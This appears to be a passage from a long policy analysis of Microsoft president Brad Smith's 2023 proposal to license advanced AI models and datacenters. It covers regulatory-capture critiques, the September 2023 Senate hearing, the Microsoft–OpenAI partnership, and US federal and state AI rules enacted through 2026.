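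Smith did not say he wanted this. He wrote in the Blueprint that the aim was not to regulate the "rich ecosystem" of existing models, and that the smaller open-source ones were clearly important. The safety measures Microsoft was building into its datacenters would keep open models available, but people would rent datacenter space to run them, from Microsoft among others.

In July 2023, two months after the Blueprint, Meta released Llama 2, a model whose weights people could download. Microsoft helped distribute it, and Meta named Microsoft its preferred partner. This makes it less likely that Microsoft wanted to get rid of open models. It was probably happy to sell computing to people who used them.

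Smith proposed help for universities as well as rules. He supported the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academics publicly funded computing and data, and wanted to open it to universities in allied countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Microsoft would also invest more in giving researchers access to its own models, and to OpenAI's through Azure.

Smith argued that the public needs academics to examine how commercial models behave. Access through Azure would allow some of this, because researchers can send a model thousands of questions and study the answers. But it normally would not let them inspect the weights or change how the model learned, and Microsoft would be supplying access to people whose job was to find problems with its own products. The public resource is therefore the more valuable half of the offer. A university that used it to build a frontier model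 would still have needed a license, but hardly any university could have afforded to build one in 2023.

### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because a government can keep competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which American airlines could fly and had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

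Smith also used aviation as an example, but he admired the FAA's safety certification of planes rather than the board's control over the number of airlines. He proposed a safety test and no limit on the number of licenses, so Stigler's example does not apply directly. Still, a safety test can keep companies out if it is expensive enough. The cost of certification is one of several reasons that Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners.

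Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan applied the capture argument to AI within weeks of the Blueprint, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Those companies would then have even more influence over policy, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

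Kapoor and Narayanan also thought concentration would make AI itself more dangerous. If thousands of applications run on the same model, one security flaw exposes all of them. If all employers screen résumés with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to get a job anywhere. Instead, they wanted a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and test the most advanced models.

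Their other main objection was that governments could not enforce a license. They considered making datacenters report heavy users, but argued that falling costs would require ever more intrusive surveillance. This is consistent with the objection about concentration, because even an unenforceable license could drive out honest competitors. A start-up with investors and an office will obey the law or give up, while a criminal group will ignore it.

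How bad this would be depends on how quickly outsiders can afford to train a model like the licensed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's example was Falcon, an open model trained on 384 GPUs for 60 days, or about 553,000 GPU-hours. At the cloud prices they cite, from $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They estimated less than $1 million because bulk buyers get discounts. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train and was much more capable. Falcon's cost suggests that the number of possible developers would grow, but it does not show that a license for models like GPT-4 would have been unenforceable in 2023.

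They also point out that the cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, about 1.7 times a year, a $50 million model would cost $1 million after about seven years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly gain for more recent models, which would shorten that to a little over two years. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain "a few years" at most. Someone who worries about catastrophic misuse might think that delay worthwhile, especially if governments used the time to prepare.

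Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, based his objection on experience of licensing. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he writes that the FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally got theirs on the understanding that they would serve goals such as fairness and a diversity of voices. Over time the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop those conditions, and the licenses came to protect the companies that held them. Wheeler thought a license for what he called "Big AI" would go the same way. (Microsoft, Google and Meta all donate to Brookings, the think tank that published his article.)

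The comparison is only partly convincing. Two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to turn away even excellent broadcasters, but nothing physical prevents a hundred companies from holding AI licenses. Wheeler's point that conditions weaken over time would still apply to the datacenter duties Smith proposed, because they are expensive for the companies that would be lobbying about them.

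Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He supported a new agency and enforceable standards, but wanted the standards to cover everyone who offers AI, including people using small open models for fraud. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) is more skeptical of a new agency, warning that it could duplicate or contradict existing regulators. It recommends reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, so that the government could learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically expanding its own capacity. A law review article by Daniel Ho and colleagues (2024) compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and cautions against heavy regulation before anyone has worked out whether the proposals are feasible.

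The capture argument is stronger if audits and incident reports would produce most of the safety, because a license would then mainly add the power to exclude competitors, which benefits incumbents. The counterargument is that an incident report arrives after the harm, and Smith was worried about harms that nobody could undo, such as an engineered virus.

The critics' argument does not depend on Smith being insincere. Microsoft could have honestly given governments all the help it promised and still ended up with rules that suited it, because its own engineers' experience would have been the main evidence of what was reasonable. Those engineers would have seen a requirement that Microsoft already met as common sense.

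### How good are the replies?

Smith answered some of this in advance by proposing to let developers run their own licensed datacenters. This was a concession, because a developer with its own datacenter pays Azure nothing. But few start-ups could have used it, because buying 10,000 GPUs takes far more money up front than renting them for four months. In practice, the right to self-host would have helped companies that were already rich, such as Google and Meta.

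A second reply is that Microsoft was asking for rules on itself. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith told the September hearing that the law should cover companies that develop AI, "like Microsoft", and companies that deploy it, "like Microsoft". Under the Blueprint, Microsoft would probably have had more duties than any other cloud company, since it ran OpenAI's models for its own products and for other businesses. The plan would therefore have burdened Microsoft, but that is consistent with the capture argument, because a company can gain from a rule that burdens its competitors more.

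Smith also wanted smaller companies to be able to get licenses, but he proposed nothing to make this easier, such as lower fees for small applicants, a deadline for the regulator's decision or public funding for the required tests. His preference for licensing deployment rather than training is better evidence of his concern for smaller companies, because it would have let a competitor build a powerful model, study it and show it to investors before paying for a full review. The competitor still could not have sold the model until it passed.

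The most persuasive reply is that an incumbent's motives do not settle whether a rule is needed. Established drug companies benefit from the cost of getting a new medicine approved, but most people still want medicines tested. If models could help someone make a virus, a license might be worth requiring even if it made Microsoft richer. On this view, the important questions are how dangerous the models were and whether a less burdensome rule would have worked as well.

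### What other companies asked for

If self-interest explains the proposal, then companies with similar businesses should have asked for similar rules. In 2023 they did so only in part.

| Company | Its position in the market | What it or its representatives asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sold access to a leading closed model | Licenses above a threshold of capability, from a new agency |
| Microsoft | Supplied OpenAI's computing and resold its models | Licenses for the models and for datacenters |
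| Google | Had its own models, cloud and AI chips | Updated rules from existing regulators, sector by sector |
| IBM | Sold AI systems to businesses | Rules for risky uses, without a new agency |
| Nvidia | Sold chips to nearly everyone | Regulation of use, with stricter licensing in high-risk sectors |
| Amazon | Ran the largest cloud | Executives objected to the government's customer checks |
| Meta | Released its models' weights | Freedom to develop and share open models |

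Some of these positions fit the companies' interests well. Nvidia sells more chips if more people build models, and Nvidia's William Dally told the senators that AI tools should be widely available and "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". He accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, which would have left the chip market largely unaffected.

Meta's position also fit its business interests, because its strategy depended on open models. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that the big companies calling for regulation wanted regulatory capture under the guise of safety. In a joint statement published that month by the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, LeCun and many other researchers warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and harm competition.

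Google's position is harder to explain, because it asked for something else even though a license would have protected it at least as well as Microsoft. It had advanced models, a large cloud and the money to meet any standard. Google may have been trying to catch up with GPT-4 and not wanted a regulator in its way, or it may have disagreed about how to regulate AI. Amazon is a similar case, since it had the biggest cloud and would have benefited from a rule that favored big licensed ones.

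The record does not fit the simple capture argument, that large companies want licenses because they are large, but it fits a narrower one better. OpenAI and Microsoft, which called most clearly for licensing the top models, were selling the best-known model, and Microsoft also proposed a license for the datacenter layer, which it supplied. But one would also expect this if they had seen the risks of GPT-4 first. They had the earliest access to it, and Smith wrote that some of what such models could do had surprised them.

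Microsoft's later behavior does not settle the matter either. If it had wanted to burden its competitors, it should have welcomed the costly customer checks that the government proposed in 2024, but it asked for lighter ones. Perhaps Microsoft had meant what it said about concentrating on the riskiest customers, or perhaps it had found out what a real rule would cost. Smith left legislators to decide the details that would have distinguished the two explanations, such as who pays for testing and whether existing models need a license.

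### How the relationship changed

Competition authorities soon looked into the partnership for reasons unrelated to licensing. In December 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began asking whether it amounted to a merger. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held significant influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so merger law did not apply. The authority added that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

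The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies in January 2024 to provide information about deals between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff reported a year later that such deals could make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information about the developer. Smith's plan raises similar concerns about an operator that is also an investor.

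By then OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft could supply. OpenAI joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion datacenter project. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to restructure their partnership in October 2025, after almost a year of difficult negotiations. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. The cap on profits ended when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit.

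The exclusive arrangement ended in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Azure would remain OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and normally get new products first. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology would last until 2032 but would not be exclusive. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the announcement partly confirmed what was happening anyway. In February, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI in turn had added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

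These changes remove one part of the conflict of interest. If a law now required OpenAI to use licensed datacenters, OpenAI could choose among several companies, as Smith had said developers would. The requirement would no longer send OpenAI's business to Azure in particular, and Amazon and Google would also benefit.

But Microsoft has more money at stake in OpenAI than before. Infobae reports that Microsoft received $10 billion, almost 11% of its revenue, from its agreements with OpenAI in the three months to September 30, 2026. In the whole of the previous financial year it received $24.1 billion, or about $6 billion a quarter. This money includes payments for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, which OpenAI must keep paying until 2030, up to a limit. Microsoft's stake had fallen slightly, to 24%, and OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion for earlier transactions. *"Around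 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's accounts, which suggests that most of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

If a regulator refused a license to OpenAI's next model, Microsoft would lose more than it would have in 2023. It would lose cloud revenue, a share of OpenAI's sales and some of the value of its stake, and OpenAI, its largest AI customer, might struggle to pay its bills. A regulator should therefore be more careful now about relying on Microsoft's reports of what OpenAI is doing on its servers.

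The looser partnership would also make Smith's datacenter license less effective. In 2023 one operator could see nearly all of OpenAI's computing. With the work spread across Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, a regulator would need honest reports from all four.

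## How did senators receive the plan?

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley already wanted to license AI models, and they treated Smith as an ally on that part of his plan. They showed much less interest in licensing datacenters. Seven senators questioned witnesses during the hearing of more than two hours on September 12, 2023, and none of them asked about a datacenter license.

### The senators' framework

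Blumenthal and Hawley had announced their framework on September 8, according to Inside Global Tech. The one-page text from Blumenthal's office has five points: licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The table compares these points with Smith's written testimony and his statements at the hearing.

| Subject | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Smith |
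|---|---|---|
| Licenses for models | For general-purpose models like GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | For highly capable models and the highest-risk uses |
| Oversight body | Independent, with power to audit applicants and strict rules on conflicts of interest | Independent; he did not discuss conflicts of interest |
| Testing before release | A condition of the license | The same |
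| Liability | The oversight body and injured people can take companies to court | Supported replacing Section 230 for AI; did not mention private lawsuits |
| Exports | Limits on sending advanced models and hardware to adversaries | Controls that tie chips, datacenters and models together |
| Transparency | Disclosures about training data, accuracy and safety; a public database that covers serious incidents | Welcomed this and suggested NIST's risk framework as a guide |
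| Consumers and children | Notice when AI makes a decision, a right to human review, strict limits on generative AI involving children | Wanted the law to protect children but named no limit |
| Datacenter licenses | Not mentioned | Requested |
| KY3C | Only the marking of deepfakes | Requested all three duties |
| Government use of AI | Not mentioned | Requested |

In May, Smith had asked for model licenses, a new regulator and testing before release, but the senators did not necessarily get these ideas from him. Altman had asked for much the same things nine days before the Blueprint came out, and Blumenthal told the hearing that he could trace the framework's proposals to comments by Altman and other witnesses. The framework did not include the datacenter license, which was more distinctively Microsoft's idea.

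The senators did more than Smith to prevent regulatory capture. Their conflict-of-interest rules might, for example, stop an official who had reviewed OpenAI's models from immediately taking a job at the company.

They also went further on liability by proposing private rights of action, which would let injured people sue without waiting for a regulator. Licensing alone would not give them that right. For example, if somebody used an AI tool to make explicit fake images of a woman, she could sue the company behind the tool even if the oversight body had no time to investigate.

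The framework would also have clarified that AI falls outside Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, mentions a separate bill by the two senators to deny AI companies this protection. Smith agreed that Congress should replace Section 230 for AI, but with "new approaches that are a better fit". That could mean ordinary liability or a new kind of protection for AI companies.

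Smith also claimed more agreement on safety brakes than there was. He wrote that the framework recognized their critical role, but its examples are telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review, for instance after a bank's software rejects a loan application. Smith wanted a way to disconnect an AI system that was about to black out a city. The framework does not require this, though its wording does not rule it out.

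Smith also proposed that government use more AI itself. He argued that countries that adopt a technology widely often do better than those that invent it. His example was the printing press, which came from Germany but was first embraced by the Dutch and English. He repeated his proposal that the government use its purchasing to spread NIST's framework, and suggested that a new NIST office help agencies apply it. Microsoft sells software and cloud services to governments, so it would have gained from this too. Blumenthal welcomed the idea of using more AI in the public sector.

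Like the Blueprint, the framework gives no rule for deciding which models need a license. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the senators, noted in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that a bill would need specific criteria.

### Was Congress ready to write a law?

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying he was "enormously encouraged" by the response to the framework and by his conversations with industry leaders like Smith. He hoped for legislation by the end of the year. He may have meant a bill rather than an enacted law, since Inside Global Tech reports that he had told a Connecticut news site he wanted a "detailed legislative proposal" by then.

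Senator Kennedy was less hopeful. He said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed, and he expected "baby steps". He thought most senators knew little about AI beyond a general impression that it could make life much better if it did not make it worse first.

Kennedy and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had a narrow bill that would give consumers the right to know when AI had produced something and who owned the AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota announced another that day, with Hawley and two other senators, to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Bills like these avoid the hardest problems with licensing, because Congress can ban a fake campaign video without setting a compute threshold or creating an agency. Hawley was also working on a comprehensive framework.

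Smith's forecast was closer to Kennedy's than to Blumenthal's. In GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, he guessed that some legislation might start to advance in 2024.

### Children, China and trust

Hawley thanked Smith for answering questions in public, then asked him the hardest questions of the afternoon. Microsoft let children use Bing Chat from age 13. Hawley asked Smith to commit to verifying users' ages and raising the minimum age, later suggesting 18.

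Smith would not commit to this without consulting his colleagues. He described a plan in South Korea for digital textbooks with an AI tutor for math, coding and English, and said he did not want to deny an eighth grader help with algebra. Hawley replied that he was asking about a chatbot that had tried to break up an adult's marriage, not about a tutor. When Smith said Microsoft was increasingly able to learn from the experience of real people, Hawley told him not to use children as guinea pigs. Smith agreed that nobody should be a guinea pig, but said technology needs real users and Microsoft was fixing problems in hours or days. Hawley objected that this meant fixing problems only after they occurred.

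Hawley then asked why parents should trust Microsoft. Smith said he wasn't asking for trust, and "that's why you have a licensing obligation". Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed, and Smith said he meant the one in the senators' framework.

This was a good argument for a law, since a company's promise should not be the only protection, but it did not answer Hawley's question about age. Even if a regulator had certified GPT-4 as safe to release, Microsoft could still have offered it to 13-year-olds unless the law separately limited children's use, as the framework proposed. Microsoft could also have raised the age limit without waiting for Congress.

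Smith was relying on licensing, which is meant to identify dangers before release, and on quick repairs, which deal with problems after users run into them. A company can do both, but Hawley was worried about the children who would use the chatbot before it was repaired.

The Hill's *Hawley presses Microsoft president over minimum age for AI-powered tool* and Seattle public radio station KUOW's *I don't want 13 year olds to be your guinea pig* both led with the dispute over a minimum age for using AI tools. The trade press was more interested in licensing, as the title of Communications Daily's *Blumenthal, Microsoft President Agreed on Need for AI Licensing* (2023) suggests.

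Hawley also asked whether Microsoft was too entwined with China, where it had a research center in Beijing and about 10,000 employees. Smith said China brought in only 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue. Hawley replied that Microsoft could then afford to leave.

Smith made his best argument for staying in China when he asked Hawley whether General Motors should keep its Chinese data in a secure datacenter run by an American company or one run by a Chinese company. Hawley said he wanted General Motors to build its cars in the United States, and they moved on.

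Senator Blackburn gave Smith his best chance to explain KY3C when she asked how companies could fight foreign influence campaigns. Smith suggested customer checks like those in banking, and Blackburn summed up his answer as a call for more due diligence by companies. Smith added that Microsoft wanted a "know your cloud" requirement so that AI systems would run in secure datacenters. Blackburn said "Okay" and then asked Hartzog about surveillance.

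Foreign influence was a difficult test case for customer checks. A government with a large budget can set up a company with genuine registration papers, so it is more likely than an ordinary criminal to pass an identity check. The operator would have to recognize an influence campaign from how the customer used the model.

### Is a license a half measure?

Hartzog's objection was more fundamental than the senators' questions. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) argues that audits, assessments and certifications are "half measures" that are necessary but, on their own, give lawmakers a false sense of having done enough. He also counts transparency, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles as half measures. In his view, companies have turned procedural checks into box-ticking that protects business models based on surveillance.

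Hartzog argues that accurate systems are, if anything, more dangerous, because they are more useful to powerful people who want to abuse them. For example, if an audit finds that a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people, and the company makes it equally accurate for everyone, the police can use it to track protesters of every race more reliably.

He therefore asked Congress for three things:

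- Liability for harmful designs, like a manufacturer's liability for a defective product.
- Duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people whose data companies hold.
- Outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public places, predictive policing and social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior.

Smith said in his opening statement that Hartzog was right about half measures. When Senator Hirono asked what a half measure was, Smith said they would have to define it, but he bet everyone could agree that half measures weren't good enough.

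Blumenthal asked whether licensing and an oversight body would be sufficient. Smith answered that licensing was "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios but would not address every issue. He added that other agencies would also have to learn to assess AI in their own fields.

Taken literally, this describes a half measure, since Hartzog also uses the term for measures that are necessary but insufficient. But Smith's answer is good on two points. Hartzog objects mainly to using half measures alone, and Smith proposed combining licensing with enforcement of existing law. A license is also stronger than an audit, because the regulator can stop a release instead of just criticizing it afterwards.

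Smith's licensing plan did not deal with Hartzog's concern about power. Later in the hearing, Hartzog said that half measures leave a company's business model and financial incentives untouched. Under Smith's plan, regulators would have checked whether a model was safe, much as the FAA does with planes, but not whether anyone should sell it. An accurate facial recognition system could pass that test. The senators' framework came closer to what Hartzog wanted because it would have let injured people sue, and he praised it for using many different tools. But it would have licensed facial recognition, while he wanted to ban it in public places.

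Hartzog's bans are incomplete too, because none of them would cover a general-purpose model that might help somebody make a virus. He also told the senators that if companies can't make something safe, it shouldn't exist. That rule would cover such a model, but somebody would have to decide whether the model is safe before people can use it, which is what Smith's licensing agency would do. The two proposals are more compatible than the argument about half measures suggests, provided that the agency can refuse a license permanently.

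### Microsoft's written answers

Smith had promised Hawley more information on several subjects. Microsoft (2023) answered seven written questions from Hawley without discussing licensing or customer checks for AI. Three of the answers are still relevant to Smith's plan.

Smith told Hawley it was good that Starbucks could run its Chinese services in "our data center" rather than a Chinese company's. According to a later written answer, Microsoft licenses cloud technology to a separate service provider in China, which operates the datacenters there and handles subscriptions, billing and technical support. The provider's contract requires it to follow Microsoft's policies when a government asks for data.

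General Motors' choice was therefore less clear than Smith had made it sound. The arrangement also complicates "know your customer", because the provider has the billing records and knows who the customers are. An American regulator could question Microsoft, but Microsoft would depend on the provider for the answers.

Hawley had also asked how often people in China had accessed MS-Celeb, a Microsoft database of faces that he believed China had used to train facial recognition software. Microsoft answered that it had retired the database in 2019 and kept no data on the location of people who had accessed it before then. This supports Smith's case for keeping better records, but his customer checks would apply to cloud services, and people can download a public database without an account.

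In its answer about age limits, Microsoft wrote that checking ages involves trade-offs between accuracy and privacy. Its Xbox division had begun a trial that August in which a small group of adult testers matched a selfie to a government ID. Microsoft thought companies needed more research before they could use such checks safely. Its answer was about children, and businesses are easier to check because operators can look at company records. But if Smith's duty covered individuals who use powerful models, operators would face the same trade-off.

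The answers also qualified Smith's sworn statement to Hawley that he did not believe an engineer in China could access a child's conversations with Bing Chat. Microsoft wrote that engineers outside the United States had no standing access to chats linked to people's names, but could get access to chats without account details when their work required it.

Microsoft did not give Hawley a figure for its AI spending in China, saying it did not track such spending by region. It reported receiving 25 data requests from Chinese law enforcement in 2021 and 2022 and rejecting all of them.

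### How much did senators ask about datacenters?

| Senator | Main subjects | Closest approach to the datacenter plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Powers of the oversight body, election deepfakes, China, exports, jobs | Said cloud companies must not help customers get around export controls |
| Hawley | Children, jobs, China | Asked where Microsoft stored children's data and who could access it |
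| Klobuchar | Election ads, voice scams, payment for news and photographs | None |
| Hirono | Disinformation after the Maui fires, jobs | None |
| Kennedy | Labels for AI content | None |
| Blackburn | Foreign influence, surveillance | Heard Smith mention "know your cloud" |
| Ossoff | Which models need a license, and for what | Heard Smith name datacenters as one of three layers to regulate |

Smith was partly responsible for this. In his opening statement he asked for licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, an independent agency, and safety brakes, but did not mention datacenter licenses or KY3C. He mentioned a licensed datacenter only once, in answer to Blumenthal's question about China. Each senator had only about five minutes at a time, and Smith may have preferred to use that time on the parts of the plan they already supported.

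Nobody at the hearing challenged the datacenter license. No senator asked whether it would cover training, how a small operator could afford it, or whether Microsoft could be trusted to report on OpenAI. Dally's warning that AI had no chokepoint came closest to a challenge, but he was talking about chips. Hawley said at the start that he had no doubt AI would benefit the witnesses' companies, but he did not connect this with the licensing plan.

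Blumenthal came closest to adopting Smith's idea. He ended the discussion of exports by endorsing checks by cloud companies on their customers. But he treated the checks as part of export control and did not propose licensing the companies that would carry them out.

The next day, Smith attended a private AI forum that Schumer had organized for senators. Tech Policy Press' *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) reports that Hawley and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wanted such meetings to be open to the public. Warren said it was a terrible precedent to let technology companies talk to senators and "answer no tough questions".

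Smith told GeekWire that he expected the executive branch to act faster than Congress. He thought President Biden might issue an executive order that fall, building on safety promises that AI companies had made to the White House in July.

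## What did governments enact instead?

No government adopted Smith's plan as a whole. The United States turned parts of it into reporting duties but dropped them less than 15 months later. California and New York passed laws on disclosure and incident reports, and the European Union required developers to notify it of their largest models. The US Commerce Department used export rules to require security measures at some datacenters abroad. As of October 2026, no American statute required a company to get a license before releasing a powerful model in the United States.

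### From a license to a report

Before the September hearing, the White House had obtained some of what Smith wanted, but only as promises. On July 21, 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and the start-up Inflection agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release. They also agreed to protect unreleased weights, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and they could still release a model that had done badly in the tests.

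Smith had guessed that President Biden would act before Congress did, and he was right. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies developing the largest models had to tell the government about:

- training runs they were planning or carrying out, and how they protected them from attack;
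- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them safe;
- the results of red-team tests.

The duty applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences. The developer in the earlier example, whose 10,000 chips together perform 10^19 operations a second, would reach the general threshold in 116 days and the biological one in less than three hours. The biological threshold might therefore have covered Smith's academic, whose small model could help somebody create a virus, if that model had learned mainly from data such as DNA.

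The order's general threshold was higher than Smith seems to have had in mind. GPT-4, his usual example of a highly capable model, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, so only later models trained with about five times as much computation would reach it.

A reporting duty also gives the government much less power than a license. If a developer's red team found that a new model gave useful help with a pathogen, the developer would have to send that result to the Commerce Department under Biden's order, but could release the model the next day. Officials could warn the public, ask the company to wait or look for another law to use, but the reporting duty did not let them block the release. With a license, the release would be illegal until officials approved it. A slow regulator would then delay the developer, but under a reporting duty the public could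 be exposed to the model before officials acted.

Reports cost a company little, do not keep competitors out, and would have given officials the information they needed to write a sensible licensing rule later. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under Biden's order in September 2024, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

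### What Congress considered

The closest thing to Smith's plan in Congress was a framework for frontier models that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of AI computing hardware would have to check their customers and report big purchases and heavy use. Developers would have to notify an oversight body before a frontier training run and get a license before releasing the finished model.

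The senators solved two problems that Smith had left open. They limited the review to four dangers (biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber), so the regulator would not have to judge whether a model was good for society. They also suggested tiered licenses, based on how widely the developer wanted to share the model. A company could then get permission to offer a model through its own servers but not to publish the weights, whereas Smith's chart had made permission all or nothing.

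They introduced a bill based on the framework in December 2024. That Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

The companies' enthusiasm had faded by then. The Blueprint had endorsed Altman's call for licensing. In May 2025 he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on the same panel as Smith. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed prior approval system, which he likened to Europe's, would be to American leadership in AI. Altman said it would be disastrous. The question was leading, and Altman could have opposed Europe's approach and still supported a narrow license, but he did not repeat his 2023 proposal.

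Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part and giving the department the information it asked for, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill is weaker than their 2023 framework because developers would have to submit to the tests but not pass them. It would also require the department to draft a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licenses. Congress had not passed the bill by October 2026.

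### State laws

States had more success, partly because they proposed less demanding rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI. Two months later California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model they release, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. They must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

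These duties cover several of Smith's requirements, including risk assessment and a flow of information to the government after release. They also cover internal use, which a license to deploy would not. But no official has to approve anything. The revenue test also protects small competitors better than anything in the Blueprint, since a start-up that trains a model above the threshold has much lighter duties until its revenue is high enough to meet the test.

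Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones will have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration, like a license, identifies developers to the state, but the office does not certify their models as safe.

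Illinois regulated a particular use of AI. A law of August 2025 reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars companies from offering it through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Smith would have put this use at the top of his technology stack, where he wanted to rely mostly on existing law.

Trump objected to the growing number of state AI laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

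### Export controls and the White House accord

In 2026 the federal government began to review frontier models without a licensing law. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that in May the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before deployment. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were alarming officials at the time. Microsoft thus accepted testing before release, as Smith proposed in 2023, but through an agreement rather than a license.

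The next month the department went much further. *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026) reports that it used export-control law, on cybersecurity grounds, to take two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market everywhere. A few weeks later the administration pressured OpenAI to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6, so at first only partners the government had vetted could use it. Both restrictions had eased by July 9.

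Export controls require a company to get a license from the Commerce Department before it sends a controlled item abroad or shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. But their purpose is to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and a company can normally sell a controlled item to Americans without permission. Export controls therefore don't address the risk that a model helps an American make a virus.

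The procedure also differs. Smith wanted published requirements that a developer could plan for before spending $50 million on training. Export control lets officials restrict one company's product suddenly, after release, on grounds that competitors may not fully know. That is useful in an emergency but a poor substitute for a license, because a developer cannot find out in advance how to avoid the same treatment.

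On September 29, 2026, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six signatories: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control that the companies are supposed to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, including whether it hacks into other systems.
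2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the company's board that oversees the rest.

The government has no part in these four layers. The accord is not legally enforceable, although its text allows for turning the measures into law later. It also sets no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

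Microsoft did not sign the accord, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch where the signatories agreed to it. Jeff Bezos of Amazon also attended, and Amazon did not sign either. Their absence from the accord matters to anyone who hoped to control AI through datacenters, because Microsoft and Amazon are the two largest cloud companies and run models for many developers. Microsoft's reasons are harder to determine. It may have found the accord too weak, or may not have wanted to sign something that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had largely written.

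### Datacenters and their customers

No government in the United States licensed AI datacenters. Biden's executive order required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The rule applied only to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, housed in one datacenter with very fast connections between the machines.

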